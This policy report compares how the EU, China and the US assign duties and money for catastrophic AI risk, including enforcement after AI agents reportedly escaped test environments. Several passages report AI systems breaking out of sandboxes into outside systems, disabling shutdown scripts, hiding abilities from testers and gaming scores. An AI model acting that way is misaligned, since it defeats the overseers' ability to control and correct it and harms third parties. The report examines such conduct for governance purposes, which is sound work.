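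The Office has grown a good deal. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, said it had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200 and complained that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. The gap has narrowed since then, but the British institute, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025, is still much larger than the safety unit.

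Further growth may not close the staffing gap. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire another 53 people, but their work would be to centralise enforcement of the whole Act and run a "sandbox", where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office, though it also notes that the safety unit has attracted some top technical researchers. Forty good specialists can probably investigate a few companies thoroughly but would struggle to test every major model soon after its release.

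The Office's budget is harder to establish than its staff numbers because the Office belongs to the Commission's technology department, and much of its cost is part of the Commission's wider spending on staff and digital programmes. If each of the 40 people in the safety unit cost an assumed €150,000 a year, including overheads, the unit would need €6 million a year before computing and outside contracts. This illustrative figure is not directly comparable with the British institute's £60 million, which also pays for computing and grants.

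The Act requires developers to test their own models, assess the risks and document the results at their own expense, and the Office checks their work. This costs the public less than having a public institute examine every model from the beginning, but the Office still needs enough expertise to notice when a company's tests are poor.

The AI Office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio among them, along with experts on cyberattacks, risk assessment and measuring computing power. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation or to the designation of a model below the computing threshold. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, AI that improves itself, and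 the difficulty of monitoring models.

The Commission can also appoint experts to carry out evaluations, either from the panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, during at least the previous twelve months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert. The precaution is sensible, but because outside evaluators often learn most about frontier models by working with the companies, the Commission may have to choose between an expert with recent experience and one whose independence is easier to defend.

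### Adoption money in the same Office

The AI Office also promotes the use of AI, and AI Safety is one of its six units. According to EUbusiness, another unit oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages adoption through Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise businesses, and AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. A third funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme for putting generative AI into new products.

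Two Commission plans set the direction for this work:

| Plan | Main sums | Main purpose | Bodies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | A target of €200 billion in investment, including €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories" | Computing, data, skills and European AI companies | The Commission and member states; the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking for public supercomputers |
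| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | About €1 billion, largely from existing EU programmes | AI in industry and public services | The Commission, with the AI Office and the Digital Innovation Hubs |

The €200 billion is a target for investment, most of it private, so it cannot be compared with a government budget. The €1 billion is closer to public spending, though much of it was already in programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. Even so, the adoption plans involve far more money than a safety unit of 40 people could cost.

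The EU's spending is adoption-centred, while its law is security-focused, by the definitions used for the other countries. The Office has to help European AI companies grow while supervising some of them. It may find it easier to be strict with an American developer than with a European one that the Commission is trying to turn into a competitor.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins gave the Commission a test case almost as soon as it could enforce the law. On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By early September the Commission had asked selected developers, which it did not name, for information about cyber security, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*,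 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

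Legal powers give the AI Office a clear advantage in obtaining information. It can set a deadline for a response, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the underlying conduct turns out to be lawful. By contrast, when Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full METR report on its research, Liam Byrne could only write letters.

The process is still slow. As of 6 December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January, about five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Some delay was unavoidable because these were the first cases under new powers. The Commission can order interim measures if it sees an urgent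 danger.

### Does the law cover a test inside a company?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question that may decide these cases. Several provisions suggest that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

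On this reading, the law would not have applied to OpenAI's research prototype or Anthropic's internal research model when they broke into other organisations' systems. The exclusion for work before release helps a company much less if it was testing a model it already sold in Europe.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote his analysis before the incidents. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that companies use internally, but finds good grounds for covering many of them. The Act applies when a developer puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union", and a general-purpose model inside such a system counts as on the market. He argues that if internal models were exempt, the law could cover weaker systems but miss the most capable ones.

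He also reads the scientific research exemption narrowly. The word "sole" excludes a model that a company also uses to develop products. To separate scientific from product research, he borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under "controlled conditions" and usually on a laboratory scale. An agent that reaches another company's servers is plainly not under control. But the criterion in the chemicals rules is whether measures to limit exposure were in place, so a company could argue that it had tried to contain the test and failed.

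Pistillo's argument would help the Commission most if OpenAI or Anthropic had already used the models for everyday work in Europe, such as writing code. It is weaker for a prototype that either company had only tested, particularly if the testing took place in the United States. He accepts that testing before any internal or public use probably falls outside the Act.

The duty to assess and reduce risks offers the Commission a more promising route. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and under the code of practice, developers should manage those risks throughout a model's life. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a model was already on the European market, the Commission could argue that a careful developer would have foreseen the danger of testing the model's hacking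 skills with the safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. If it was an unreleased prototype, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model would still be an obstacle.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable claim to authority over models already on sale, but its claim over prototypes is doubtful. If that second claim failed, the EU would have the same pre-release gap as Britain and the United States. Legislators could close it with clearer wording. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models.

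### National security stays with 27 governments

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the AI Act therefore excludes AI systems insofar as companies or governments use them for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. For example, a model that helps someone make a nerve agent could be both a systemic risk for the AI Office and a national security matter for France or Poland.

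The Office could test such a model, require better safeguards and take it off the market. But it could not investigate the people trying to make the weapon, and its powers over developers give it no right to see member states' intelligence. If a French agency learned that a group was using a particular model, the Office might not know unless France told it. The Office also could not use the Act to inspect an AI system that a company supplied exclusively to an army, even if that system was hard to control.

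Cyber security is better organised at EU level. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's specialists, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warns that advanced AI can create tools for exploiting software flaws in "minutes or hours" and endanger infrastructure. The AI Act has no similar arrangement for combining the Office's model tests with national intelligence on biological weapons or with emergency plans for an AI system that escapes control. Each government has to combine these itself, and a small member state may have neither the technical staff to understand the Office's findings nor an intelligence service large enough to add to them.

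## China: AI risk within the state's security and emergency plans

China's national government regulates AI, runs the intelligence services and plans for disasters, so it could combine model tests, intelligence and emergency planning more easily than the EU can. Official Chinese documents also describe loss of control over AI at some length, unlike Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models. But most of these passages appear in general plans or voluntary guidance, and China's main AI programme aims to spread AI throughout the economy.

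The documents are also easy to misread in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. A Chinese "AI safety framework" could equally be translated as an "AI security framework". A translator's note explains the word's two meanings in *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

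### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released the adoption programme, AI Plus, on 26 August 2025 as instructions to ministries and provincial governments. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan* (2025), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives the main targets as more than 70% adoption of new AI applications, such as agents and smart devices, by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These rates measure the spread of applications, so they can't be compared directly with Canada's goal of 60% of businesses by 2034, but China's ambition is plainly greater.

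AI Plus covers industry, research, government and daily life. It is an umbrella strategy with no single fund behind it, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). It contains little on security. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) reports that it ends by calling for AI legislation, better security assessment and filing of AI systems, and flexible regulation that varies with the level of risk.

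China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets priorities for 2026 to 2030 and influences what ministries spend. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that studies AI safety, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Most concern productive uses of AI. The government also wants to explore "pathways towards AGI" but gives no date.

The government promises a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", as translated in The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), including safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only concrete dangers in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia AI considers the general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but a ministry could then satisfy the plan by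 building a good system for detecting deepfakes.

### Loss of control in the governance framework

The catastrophic risks appear in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee, TC260, has published three editions under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The first edition, in September 2024, already covered AI that makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build. It also warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

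Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). The drafters made the scenario more specific, saying that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before seeking power. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also notes growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

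That second concern is in tension with AI Plus, which promotes open-source AI. In the latest edition, TC260 acknowledges the weaknesses of open models, but it also criticises closed ones because outsiders can't inspect their safety mechanisms.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can predict and control. It then describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers or acquire access without permission, and others that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to get better scores. The last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, though the passage does not name OpenAI.

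The framework is more specific about such behaviour than the national strategies of Canada and Australia. For example, it distinguishes criminals who use AI for hacking from agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 says such agents could cause a large cyber incident without warning. A government that recognises this difference is less likely to repeat Australia's mistake of treating an attack by a runaway agent as ordinary hacking.

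But TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. It proposes to "actively study" common norms on catastrophic risk, which implies that China does not yet have them. It lists catastrophic risks alongside biased algorithms, unlawful content and foreign export controls on chips, so a company or ministry could address much of the list without addressing the catastrophic risks.

### Who holds which duty

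| Body | Duty on AI | Means of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lead regulator; guides the governance framework | Binding rules, registration of algorithms and security assessments |
| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Writes the framework, technical standards and emergency guidelines | Expert recommendations; no power to punish companies |
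| Ministry of State Security | Protects the state against espionage and other threats, including those involving AI | Intelligence and police powers; no published task of testing frontier models |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure | Planning and investment decisions |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes and oversees industry, including AI | Industrial policy and rules for industry |
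| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Negotiates with other governments on AI | Diplomacy |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects research institutions and represents them abroad | Research and meetings; no power over companies |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* identifies the CAC as the lead AI regulator, but no published document makes one body responsible for catastrophic risk. In March 2026 the development commission called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks. Six months later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, made a similar call, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). This suggests that neither the commission nor the ministry thought China had a comprehensive system.

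These bodies answer to the State Council and the Communist Party. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. Members of China's legislature and its advisory body can raise concerns, and three warned in March about AI-powered hacking. But they have much less power than a British or American legislative committee to make an agency explain itself in public.

The last body in the table is the association that Chinese institutions present abroad as their AI safety institute. They launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). It is a network of existing institutions rather than a government laboratory like the British institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the main study of the association, credits prominent researchers with creating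 it and warns of "substantial domestic challenges".

A network has some advantages. Its members already employ good researchers, and foreign scientists may find it easier to work with a university than with the CAC. But the association can't require a company to submit a model or act on a bad result. A foreign government with an urgent warning about a Chinese model would do better to contact the Chinese government directly. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

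### Binding rules and guidance

China has binding AI rules, but they mostly concern dangers other than catastrophic risk. White & Case describes the Interim Measures on generative AI services as the country's first administrative regulation specific to generative AI. Together with rules on registering algorithms and assessing their security, they give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) real control over public chatbots and similar services. A newer regulation covers AI companions and bans virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

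The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause created no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The first national AI security standards, described in *AI Safety in China #21*, deal with current harms rather than the risks of frontier models. A developer could therefore meet the standards without testing whether its model would resist being shut down.

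The governance framework is voluntary. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies went somewhat further by issuing guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents that describes eleven threats and proposes eight new standards.

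Companies in China probably treat guidance as more than optional, because a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to follow advice the CAC helped to write. But outsiders can't easily check this informal pressure, and officials can relax it without announcing anything.

Like the EU's AI Act, the binding rules don't cover a model that a company is still testing internally, because the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public. Models from Chinese companies, like those from American ones, can be dangerous during testing. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

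A comprehensive AI law could close the gap, but none was imminent in March 2026. The legislature's leaders promised only to strengthen "legislative research". Three groups of legal scholars have written model laws, and a Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that research into broader legislation was speeding up.

### Emergency plans

China divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities are extending this system to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. But concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. These two phases matter most when an AI system can copy itself or attack many targets at once, because there may be little time to respond.

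The paper proposes filling the gap with methods from the frontier safety policies of leading AI companies. A developer would test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results would trigger measures decided in advance. For example, if a test showed that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, the developer might have to strengthen the model's safeguards before anyone outside the company could use it. The proposal fits well with the Chinese system, which already sorts emergencies by severity, but someone would still need to check the developer's tests.

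TC260 has written emergency response guidelines for AI, but Concordia AI found that they barely mention frontier risks. In June 2026 the State Council issued a plan to modernise the whole emergency system by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) summarises the plan's tasks as workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief, and an incident such as an AI agent breaking into a bank's servers does not fit easily into either category.

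In March, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, suggested a mechanism that would bring several departments together to handle AI emergencies and hold regular drills. Drills would be a cheap way to work out whether the CAC, the police or the affected ministry should take charge of an incident.

### Evidence of spending

China has published no budget for reducing catastrophic AI risk or for the association, so a security share like Britain's or Canada's cannot be calculated. The development commission's chairman has cited a forecast that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, but this measures economic output, not public spending.

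Research output offers some indirect evidence of funding. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports Concordia AI's count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up nearly 60% from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten. This research is clearly funded, and much of the money presumably comes from ordinary university and laboratory budgets, where it isn't labelled as AI safety spending.

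The papers don't show how much anyone spends on testing models or preparing for emergencies. Researchers outside established institutions seem especially short of money. The writer Nick Corvino describes them as having "basically no money", though he gives no total. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the figures don't list AI safety separately. Foreign donors cannot easily make up the shortfall, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner.

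### How much weight the warnings carry

The main reason to take the warnings seriously is who has made them. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*). Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals that threatened human survival. Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Days later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

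The first reason for scepticism is that Chinese leaders also count political threats as AI risks. Chen's essay of 13 September listed six main risks, among them a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He feared hostile use of AI against the country's institutions and ideology (Business Standard, 2026, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*). Chen also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Party may regard both this danger and cheap, persuasive political writing as threats to national security, but only the danger to infrastructure is a catastrophic risk. Money and staff for "AI security" could therefore go mainly to censorship.

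Beijing has also refused to slow down. When the head of Anthropic proposed coordinated restraint in September, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Beijing's concern about AI risk may still be sincere, since Trump opposes a slowdown too and many people who fear AI disasters doubt that a pause would work. Its earlier talks with the Biden administration give a better reason to doubt its sincerity. A specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical expertise, and thought they had come mainly to gather information.

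The warnings have become more frequent and specific since 2024, which is hard to explain if they are only for show, particularly in documents written for Chinese companies. But they have had little effect on those companies' legal obligations. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda even before Mythos, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. That still seems true of the rules, though the rhetoric is no longer so undecided.

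The CAC could change this fairly quickly because it already assesses public AI services before launch. It could add tests for loss of control and for help with biological weapons without waiting for a new agency or a comprehensive law. It would need specialists to run these tests, many of whom work in the universities and laboratories that already publish on the subject.

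## Proposals for assigning duties and money more fully

Most governments outside China would need a law, a budget, or at least a decision about who is in charge before they could require tests for catastrophic risk. Since 2023, think tanks and legislators, mostly in the United States, have proposed several ways to meet these needs. The later proposals are more specific about powers, but few include cost estimates.

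### A British design from 2023

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* was an early proposal from two British research groups: the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. It was published in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley Park summit. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; first use; and gradual spread through society. They wanted the government to deal with each risk as close to its source as possible. They argued that because nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model, the government would have to combine rules for health care or banking with controls on how companies develop the models.

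Their recommendations had three goals: making AI development more visible to the government, promoting good practice, and creating incentives and enforceable rules. British policy in December 2026 matched some of them:

| Proposal of 2023 | British position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More reporting on models to regulators | Partly in place: developers share models with the AI Security Institute, but voluntarily, and it is not a regulator |
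| Systematic collection of AI incidents | Ministers are considering how to identify serious incidents and near misses |
| Measurement of trends such as job losses | Money announced for an AI economics institute and research on jobs |
| Assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, especially for frontier models | Voluntary tests before release; no legal requirement |
| "Red lines" where autonomous agents may not run critical infrastructure | No such limits in the October 2026 package, which pays for agents in cyber defence |
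| Licensing, registration or liability for developers | No frontier AI law; a consultation on liability for cyber breaches is due in 2027 |

Britain has gone furthest on the proposals that needed only money and the companies' consent, and has done least on those that needed a law. This does not prove that the briefing influenced ministers, who had already announced the taskforce that became the institute. Like the 2021 strategy, the briefing did not say which department should carry out its recommendations or what they would cost. It addressed them only to "policymakers".

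### Three capacities for the US government

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a much fuller design in November 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that companies understand frontier models but lack the government's secret intelligence and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the whole country. It proposes that the federal government build three capacities.

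The first is situational awareness, the ability to detect and understand new capabilities and risks. The Commerce Department's testing centre would lead the government's work on AI risks. It would test American models partly to anticipate what later ones could do, since cheaper, foreign and open-weight models usually soon match a frontier model's abilities. Early warning would give the government time to strengthen defences against disease or cyberattack. Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the White House science office would prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation failed.

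A company that publishes its model's faults can look worse than a rival that doesn't publish its own. One developer reportedly received legal advice not to help the government test for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the developer to liability or regulation.

The second capacity is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly. A typical federal regulation takes two or three years. In the 180 days that the Trump administration took to write its AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. A working group led jointly by the science office and the National Security Council would list the legal powers available in different emergencies, decide in advance who must be told, and report to Congress, at first every three months. Some of the emergency powers were unreliable. President Biden had used the Defense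 Production Act to make developers report on their models, but its main provisions lapsed in September 2025.

The third is incident response. The cyber security agency CISA would update its response plans with AI companies and run regular exercises. A new AI Security Review Board, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence, would investigate serious incidents. Its model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members and no subpoena power, and had completed only three major investigations since 2021. The Trump administration dismissed that board's members in early 2025.

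The attack on Hugging Face would have been an obvious first case for such a board, since METR, which investigated it, cannot compel a company to hand over documents. Egan and colleagues also wanted a definition of "AI incident" that distinguished between attacks on AI systems, attacks using AI, and failures or misuse of AI systems that endanger infrastructure or national security.

The design's main strength is that it assigns most tasks to a named body. But it gives a cost only for the testing centre and does not say where in government the review board would sit. President Trump's June 2026 order also took a different approach, giving the National Security Agency the final say on which models count as dangerously capable at hacking.

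### Where the $59.2 million comes from

Egan and colleagues calculate the centre's needs from a list of staff. They assume a salary of $190,000, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale, then add 30% for benefits and 50% for overheads:

$190,000 × 1.8 = $342,000 per person, and 100 people × $342,000 = $34.2 million.

| Item | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber experts | 10 | $3.4m |
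| Biology experts | 10 | $3.4m |
| Experts on Chinese Communist Party influence in models | 10 | $3.4m |
| Experts on risks from foreign adversaries | 5 | $1.7m |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | $6.8m |
| Information security specialists | 10 | $3.4m |
| Leadership, liaison, legal, operations and other staff | 35 | $12.0m |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | – | $20.0m |
| Computing | – | $5.0m |
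| Total | 100 | $59.2m |

The calculation gives the cost of 100 staff but no reason for choosing that number. It includes as many posts for Communist Party influence as for biology, although a model that repeats propaganda is not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here. The $5 million for computing looks low, given that one company's test over the summer involved about 1,200 agents. The salary may also be too low, since OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its evaluation team.

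Even so, a legislator can change a line item in the estimate and see the effect on the total, which is harder with a round sum. The estimate is about six times the $10 million maximum for 2026, more than double the administration's request for 2027, and nearly three times the $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill.

### New powers in the US proposals of 2026

Three proposals in Congress went beyond funding the centre. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a draft for comment (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran followed in July with a bill on shutting models down (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate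 Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework without legislative text (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Kill Switch Act | Cantwell framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | Commerce Department's testing centre | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | NIST for standards |
| Testing | Centre evaluates models; licensed private auditors check large developers | No routine testing | Continuous testing by government and third parties |
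| Orders to correct | Through a court, at the request of federal or state attorneys general | Yes, after a covered incident | Undecided |
| Orders to shut down | No direct power for the centre | Yes, after a covered incident | Undecided |
| Maximum fine | $1m a day | $2m a day; $20m for defying an order | Undecided |
| State AI laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | No general override | No provision reported |
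| Money | $100m a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | None authorised | No sum reported |

The House draft depends mostly on companies' own safety plans. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan and follow it. They would report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A private auditor licensed by the centre would check both the plan and the company's compliance. The developer would hire the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, though the centre could revoke its licence for a lack of independence.

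The draft covers models that a company uses internally and the risk that they get around human oversight. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The override of state laws drew the most objections. It would apply to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not to state laws on how people use AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new dangers while Congress was deadlocked. Trahan's office replied that safety standards for developers work better at federal level and that state attorneys general would help enforce them. On frontier safety, this reply is partly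 persuasive, since three different sets of rules for the same model create more paperwork and may not make people safer. But a federal law with weak enforcement would leave people less protected than a strict state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) considered the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

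The AI Kill Switch Act would grant the strongest power of the three. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. Once the secretary of homeland security had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, a company could be ordered to do anything from suspending one user to turning off the model. The company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied the order for 30 days could face $600 million in penalties.

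Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

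The last of these has no minimum level of harm, so read literally it could cover a fairly minor malfunction, although the order would have to be proportionate. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. The department could argue that once the agents had escaped, the test was no longer "in a controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. OpenAI could answer that it was still structured testing, which the bill does not define.

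The text Lieu published is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the exclusion. The official U.S. House record lists the introduction date as 23 July. Legislators could fix the problem by covering any test that affects an outside system.

Two other objections concern the shutdown itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The bill lets officials inspect a company's systems to verify a shutdown, but this is little help if a copy is already running on someone else's computers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the effect on businesses that depend on the model. The bill deals better with this objection, since the department would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and could require companies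 to plan for a move to a backup or an older version. Supporters compare the switch to a car's brakes, which Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called "the reason cars go fast" in a release from Rep. Lieu's office.

Cantwell's framework comes closest to preventing failures like the summer's. Its standards would cover loss of control, agents that escape from test environments, and systems that might bypass safety controls by improving themselves. Security agencies might test whether AI systems can help with nuclear or biological weapons, while outside specialists might test for deception. The framework sets out no means of enforcing these tests, because a committee aide said the penalties would have to be negotiated.

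### What national security practitioners want

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work on national security about many of these problems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. It also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

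*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, out of 350 whom the institute invited through professional contacts and recommendations. All were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government. Their median government service was ten years. They answered more than 70 questions on threats, timelines, warfare and policy, with optional sections for specialists, and the institute offered each of them $150. The sample was not random, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

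Respondents were most worried about hostile misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, which 72% ranked among the top three threats. The gaps in defence they named most often were speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

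The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. This result drew the most attention, but it rests on only the 56 respondents who gave a definite answer to both of the relevant questions. Of those, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% placed it in the same range. The majority is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Many of the others declined to name an acceptable level of risk, which is reasonable given how hard the question is.

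The findings on policy are more useful for choosing between designs. More respondents considered testing and evaluation effective at reducing catastrophic risk than any other measure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the share as 79% in one place and 74% in another, but it is the highest on either figure. International coordination came last, at 44%. In written answers, many respondents said the government could not independently check companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted their worry that this dependence on companies could let the industry shape its own regulation.

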